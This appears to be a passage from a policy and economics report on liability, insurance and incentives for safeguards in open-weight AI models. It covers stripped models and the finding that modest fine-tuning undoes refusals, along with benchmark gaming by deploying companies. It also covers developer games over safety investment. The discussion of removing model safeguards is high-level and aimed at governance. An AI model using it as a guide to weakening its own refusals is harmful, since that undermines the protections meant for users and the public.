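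Commercial hosts seem to offer few stripped models. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter. Hosts may fear liability or bad publicity, or may see little demand from businesses. 10a Labs describes an exception, a commercial service that commissioned a stripped model and sells access to it.

The formula barely applies to someone who wants a stripped model for fraud. That person expects to stay anonymous, so *q* is close to zero, and chooses the model because it lacks the safeguard. Gomes likewise argues that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but does nothing about non-commercial misuse. The large download totals are therefore weak evidence that liability contracts have made ordinary companies careless.

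### Companies with no indemnity to lose

A company that downloads weights usually has no copyright indemnity to lose by turning off a filter.

A self-hosting company still has a reason to keep the filter, because it pays for the copyright suit itself. In the marketing agency example, this reason was half as strong as the one a conditional indemnity gave.

A self-hosting company loses no protection against injury claims, since the large vendors' indemnities don't cover them. But it may lose the vendor's instructions, such as Microsoft's list of required filters and tests. For a small company with no safety staff, losing those instructions may matter more than losing the indemnity.

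### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers once hoped that cyber insurance would make their customers more secure, because careful companies would pay less. But *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019), which examined documents that American insurers had filed with state regulators, found that many insurers charged a flat rate. Others adjusted the rate for a company's size or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones took account of particular security controls. A British study by the Royal United Services Institute, *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), concluded that cyber insurance had so far fallen short of expectations as a way to improve security.

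After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, before they would sell or renew a policy. This probably raised security standards among companies that wanted cover, but it is hard to say by how much, because the attacks also gave those companies a reason to improve.

AI insurers can't just reuse the cyber checklist. According to Hinton, Erin Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that standard cyber controls would have helped partly in 28 of them and not at all in the other 329. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the question, and classifying the incidents involves judgment, but the main result is easy to believe because a login check can't establish whether a model's dosage advice is correct. Hinton also reports that some insurers now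 use technical evaluation and certification of a model's behaviour to distinguish between customers, which is closer to what the single-company formula requires.

### Making protection depend on a retest

An insurer or a seller of indemnities could cover a modified model on condition that the company retests it after every change. The company would run the same questions before and after fine-tuning, keep the results, and repair the model or add a filter if refusals fell below an agreed level. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* already recommends that companies re-evaluate safety after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, and record which parts of the original safety documentation still apply.

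Such a condition would give a company that doesn't suspect a problem a reason to test, because it would get a lower premium for doing so. The company would then find out whether there was a problem. In an indemnity, the condition could also replace the usual exclusion for modified models, so that a customer that fine-tuned carefully would keep its cover.

The test needs enough questions to detect a fall in the model's refusal rate. If the rate falls from *r*₁ to *r*₂ and each version of the model answers *n* questions, the standard error of the measured difference is about √((*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)) / *n*). For a fall from 95% to 90%, that is 5.2 percentage points with 50 questions and 1.7 points with 500. A 50-question test could therefore easily miss a fall that a 500-question test would normally detect.

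Cost limits how often a full test is worthwhile for the company. Suppose its premium falls by $150,000 a year if it keeps the help line's $100,000 filter and retests after each change to the model. If each test costs $10,000 and the company fine-tunes the model four times a year, it spends $140,000 and still gains. With six changes it spends $160,000, and it would rather pay the higher premium. A sensible condition might require a short test after small changes, and a full test after large changes or whenever the short test shows worse results.

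The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed that the same model can pass one benchmark and fail another, so a company that chose its own test could pick one its model passes. It could also train the model on the published questions. The insurer should pick the test, keep some of the questions secret and include dangers specific to the customer's business. It should also require the company to test the exact file it will use, because Fraser and colleagues found that scores can differ by several points between two runs of the same training.

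If the insurer can refuse to pay because the company missed a test, a victim of the company with $2 million in assets may collect $2 million instead of $10 million, and the company loses no more than it would have lost uninsured. It would be better for the insurer to pay the victim and then recover a fixed sum, such as $500,000, from the company. Compulsory motor insurance works similarly in many countries, where the insurer pays the injured person first and may then claim against a driver who broke the policy's terms.

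A small company still has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily. Its business customers are probably in the best position to insist on one. A hospital that buys a help line from a start-up could require $10 million of cover that expressly includes AI, and ask to see the latest test results before each new version goes live.

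## Whether developers have reason to build safeguards that last

A company can retest its own copy of a model to find out whether fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. If 1,000 companies start from the same weights, each has to run the test and pay for any repair. The developer could instead make the refusals more resistant to fine-tuning before release, which would improve the starting model for all of them.

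There is an economic argument that developers will spend less on lasting safeguards than the prevented harm could justify. A developer can lower the risk for all its users at once, but it bears little of the harm when something goes wrong, and the users who would benefit have no easy way to pay it for safer weights.

### A $5 million benefit that nobody pays for

Suppose 1,000 companies run the same open-weight model, and each has a 0.2% chance a year of causing a $10 million injury. For $1 million a year, the developer could keep the model's refusals robust enough to cut that chance to 0.15%. This would save the companies $5 million a year in total, but only $5,000 each on average, so no single company would spend $1 million on it.

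Let *s* be the share of the harm that the developer expects to bear, *N* the number of companies and *C* the cost of the safeguard. As before, *Δp* is the fall in the probability of harm and *H* is its size. Liability alone gives the developer a reason to build the safeguard only if

*s* × *N* × *Δp* × *H* > *C*

In this example, *s* × $5 million must exceed $1 million, so the developer has to expect to bear more than 20% of the harm. With 10,000 companies, the threshold would be only 2%. The argument is therefore weaker for the most popular models, provided that injured people can sue the developers.

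### How much of the harm reaches the developer

A developer with a disclaimer still bears a share of the harm, because injured outsiders can sue. If outsiders suffer 60% of the harm and courts make the developer pay for a quarter of that, the developer's share is 15%. The safeguard then saves the developer $750,000, still less than it costs. An enforceable indemnity like Meta's would shift that 15% back to the users, to the extent they could pay.

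*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work on accident law to this problem. When several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that shields one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in doing so. The paper finds that it is difficult to hold the provider of a defective model liable under product liability law, and that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for these systems.

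Colorado looks like a partial exception. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the state's 2026 law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by their relative fault. But this applies only to state discrimination cases over important decisions that certain automated tools materially influenced, so it would not help the hospital patient injured by a drug combination.

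Reputation and paid products also give developers a reason to build safeguards that last. Many sell access to the same models they give away. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds that a company's experience with one developer's model makes it cheaper to keep adapting models from the same family, so a free release can lead to later business. If sturdier refusals brought in $300,000 of extra profit, the developer with a 15% share would gain $1.05 million in total and build the safeguard.

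These rewards give developers little reason to make safeguards durable, though. A developer can protect its own hosted service with a filter, but the filter does nothing for people who downloaded the weights. Buyers will also notice a wrong answer sooner than they notice that fine-tuning would remove a refusal. Most developers probably bear little of the harm, but that is not inevitable.

### Whether users could buy safety together

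If all 1,000 companies paid $1,000 each, they could fund the safeguard and gain $4,000 apiece. But the weights are public, so a company that pays nothing gets the same model. If only 200 joined, each would have to pay $5,000 and would gain nothing. A large host could fund the safeguard more easily. If it served 300 of the companies, the protection would be worth $1.5 million to them, and the host could cover the whole cost if it could recover most of that value through its prices.

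Even a developer that charges for access may invest too little in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer selling to several competing companies. The developer chooses how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each company, and then the companies add their own safety training. Only the companies pay for accidents, but the developer can charge more for a safer model.

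However, the developer gets only part of the gain. Suppose it captures half through subscription fees, and a parameter for how well its safety data carries over to the companies' tasks is 0.5. As long as the companies still add some training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The companies would be better off paying for more data, but they don't reach that outcome by negotiating separately.

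In Tsoy's analysis, when companies use a free open-weight model, the final level of safety depends on what each company buys for itself and is generally lower than with a paid supplier. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic ones.

Making users liable can also put indirect pressure on a developer, because users may avoid a risky tool. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models this as a game between an AI firm and a physician who is liable for relying on a tool that works worse for some patients. In the model, physicians can overuse the tool when liability is low, underuse it at intermediate levels and overuse it again when liability is high, depending on how strongly liability affects the firm's design. The pressure on developers is probably weak when weights are free, since the developer loses no sale when a hospital stops using them.

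### The fine-tuning game

A series of game-theoretic models examines how a developer and a company that adapts its AI model share the work. The first, *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), calls the developer a generalist and the company a specialist. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then builds the model to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it. In the paper's example, the developer reaches level 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. The product earns 25, and the developer takes 80% of that. Some specialists improve the model, while others sell it unimproved or stay out of the market.

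*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) applies the game to safety. In its model, a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either party before the two agree on how to split the revenue. A safer product earns more revenue, and each further safety improvement costs more than the last.

In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety level, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The results below follow from the paper's formulas if the parties split revenue equally.

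| Minimum safety level | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, each party adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and stops because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If regulation then holds the specialist to a minimum of 0.49, the developer spends nothing on safety, because it knows the specialist must make up any shortfall or leave the market. The specialist does all the work and the product ends up slightly less safe than before. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and at the bottom of that range safety falls by a quarter.

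Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both parties receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist backfires. They found the same effect in simulations where the parties also chose how much to invest in performance.

Companies might welcome regulation of both parties because, as the last row of the table shows, safety doubles and each party earns a third more. They can't reach this result with a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and its promise is believable only if a rule binds it. Once the developer had built to 0.5, an unregulated specialist would stop at 0.75 and earn 0.313, leaving the developer with only 0.125.

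In Tsoy's model, a stricter minimum for the companies never backfires by lowering the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model, which has simpler costs and doesn't directly address competition or bargaining. Timing probably matters too. In the fine-tuning game, the parties fix the split before the developer invests, so neglecting safety doesn't reduce the developer's share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, and a less safe AI model earns the developer less.

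Neither result fully applies to free weights. In the fine-tuning game, a developer that receives none of the revenue would add no safety with or without a rule, so a rule could not cause it to reduce safety. The risk that a rule backfires is greater when the developer shares in the revenue, as Moonshot may under its agreements with large hosts. The game also assumes that a specialist can only add safety, but fine-tuning often weakens refusals. Finally, the game covers minimum standards that a regulator enforces perfectly, which are much more predictable than a lawsuit.

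### What safeguards can withstand

Liability can't make developers build a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Casper and colleagues report that modest further training still undoes the refusals and "unlearning" methods that developers add after the main training. Inventors of a defence often report that it resists thousands of hostile examples, but independent tests have usually broken it much sooner. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal burdensome.

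For some dangers, filtering the training data has worked better than training the model to refuse. If a model never learns a hazardous field of science, someone has to teach it that field, which is harder than removing a refusal. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has been much less successful at making simple habits, such as refusing harmful requests, hard to remove. A filtered model may also use dangerous knowledge it never learned if someone gives it the right document.

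These findings are discouraging, but much of the research concerns deliberate attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. The 1,000 companies in the example mostly need refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning, and a safeguard could meet that need even if it failed against a determined attacker.

The modifier also controls part of the risk. *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) reports that 5.2% of test attacks on an original model produced harmful results. After fine-tuning, the average was 19.4% with one training method and 7.7% with another. According to the paper, these levels reflect its training data more than fine-tuning in general, but the gap between the two methods suggests that a modifier's choices can greatly affect the risk.

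*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers it unlikely that developers could predict or mitigate the risks of every modification to their models, while those who modify the models may lack the information to manage those risks themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that fixes issued after release help only the companies that choose to install them.

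Developers could at least measure how well their models' refusals last. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Shared liability and the decision to release

A law could make the developer pay part of the damages. To see how this affects open release, suppose the developer in the example gains $2 million a year from publishing the weights, through reputation and sales of its hosted service. Expected harm is $20 million a year without the safeguard and $15 million with it.

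| Liability rule | Developer's result without the safeguard | Developer's result with the safeguard | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $2 million | $1 million | Releases without it |
| Pays 5% of all harm | $1 million | $0.25 million | Releases without it |
| Pays 30% of all harm | −$4 million | −$3.5 million | Keeps the weights private |
| Pays 30% of the harm, but only if it omitted the safeguard | −$4 million | $1 million | Releases with it |

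No fixed share of liability works here, because the developer prefers to build the safeguard only if its share is above 20%, but can afford to release the safer model only if its share is below about 7%. A fixed share also weakens the deploying company's reason to run a filter, as in the help-line example.

Making the developer's share of liability depend on fault avoids both problems. A careful developer owes nothing, so the deploying company bears all the remaining harm and still has a reason to be careful. Even a 6% share would then persuade the developer to build the safeguard.

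This works only if courts can tell which safeguards a careful developer would build, which is hard without a settled standard. A developer that had built the safeguard would still keep the weights private if courts wrongly held it liable more than about 22% of the time, because its expected damages would then exceed $1 million.

Dividing blame among several companies case by case is also hard. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from American law on cleaning up polluted sites, so that each contributor would be liable for its share unless it showed otherwise. Such a rule would give large developers a good reason to keep test records, but a university might stop publishing, since even a successful defence costs money.

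The paper also considers pooled compensation. The American vaccine injury fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, without the government finding that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay victims who can't trace a model's history. But if every developer paid the same levy, the fund would do no more for safety than flat-premium insurance.

Developer liability probably burdens open models more than closed ones. If a law merely moves existing liability from companies to a developer that charges them for access, Tsoy finds that investment in safety stays the same and the developer raises its fee. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise, so it would have to accept the loss, build safeguards or stop releasing weights.

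If open releases carried new liability, developers of the most capable open models might be the first to stop releasing them openly. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies laws that exempt sufficiently open models from regulatory costs. In its analysis, a developer gains reputation from a fully open release and revenue from a closed one. Developers of stronger models generally give up more revenue by opening them, so an exemption has to be worth more to persuade them. Extreme requirements can lead a developer to release nothing at all. New liability for open releases would have the opposite effect to an exemption. The analysis leaves out safety risks, a limitation stated in the paper, so it can help predict which developers would publish their models but can't determine whether they should.

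### A safe harbour for documented testing

A safe harbour protects a company from certain claims if it meets stated conditions. A developer might qualify by fine-tuning its model on several ordinary datasets, measuring how often the model refuses requests before and after, and publishing the results with a warning. If this cost $100,000, a developer that otherwise expected to pay $1 million, or 5% of the harm, would have good reason to do it.

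Testing alone, however, doesn't make the model safer. Once the developer was fully protected, liability would give it no reason to spend another $1 million on the safeguard. The published results could still help the 1,000 companies. If a hospital learned that fine-tuning usually cuts refusals from 95% to 70%, it would know that it needed a filter, or might choose a sturdier model.

The safe harbour should therefore be narrow. It could cover harm from the kinds of fine-tuning the developer tested, but not harm from a serious defect that the developer found in testing and left unfixed when a reasonable fix existed. An outside body should choose the tests. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that score well. No standard testing procedure exists yet, so an early safe harbour would need regular revision.

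Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers, which could supply the first version of the tests. They expect that some binding duties on developers will also be necessary, but warn that these could make developers too restrictive about modifications. Developers of open-weight models can restrict modifications most reliably by not publishing the weights. An inexpensive test with a clear reward seems less likely than open-ended liability to push developers toward such restrictions, especially small laboratories.

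### Developer immunity

The case for immunity is that open release creates benefits the developer isn't paid for. Tse and colleagues list independent safety research, use where sensitive data must stay on site, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. Z.ai, which helped develop their framework, publishes open weights and so has an interest in the question, but these benefits are real.

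If each of the 1,000 companies gains $50,000 a year from the model, the total benefit is $50 million and the expected harm is $20 million. Releasing the model without the safeguard is then far better than not releasing it, so immunity is better than making the developer liable for 30% of all harm. Releasing it with the safeguard is better still, because the safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm. But under immunity, the developer has no financial reason to add the safeguard unless the gain in reputation or sales covers its cost.

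If each company gained only $10,000, the model would do more harm than good, but an immune developer would still release it. Companies that expected to pay for the harm would not deploy it, since each would face an expected cost of $20,000. Companies with few assets might deploy it anyway, and their victims would have nobody else to sue. How well immunity for developers works therefore depends heavily on whether deploying companies can pay or have insurance that covers AI. Conditional immunity, like that in the RISE Act, at least requires some disclosure in return.

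Supporters of immunity can also argue that strict rules would send companies to other suppliers. Gomes similarly argues that restricting access may push demand towards offshore providers and informal channels, where oversight is weaker. The evidence is indirect, since it includes chip smuggling and employees using AI tools their employers had banned, neither of which is a response to liability. But most of what American enterprises spend on open-source models already goes to Chinese ones. A rule that bound only American developers could reduce the supply of American open-weight models without making the most widely used models safer.
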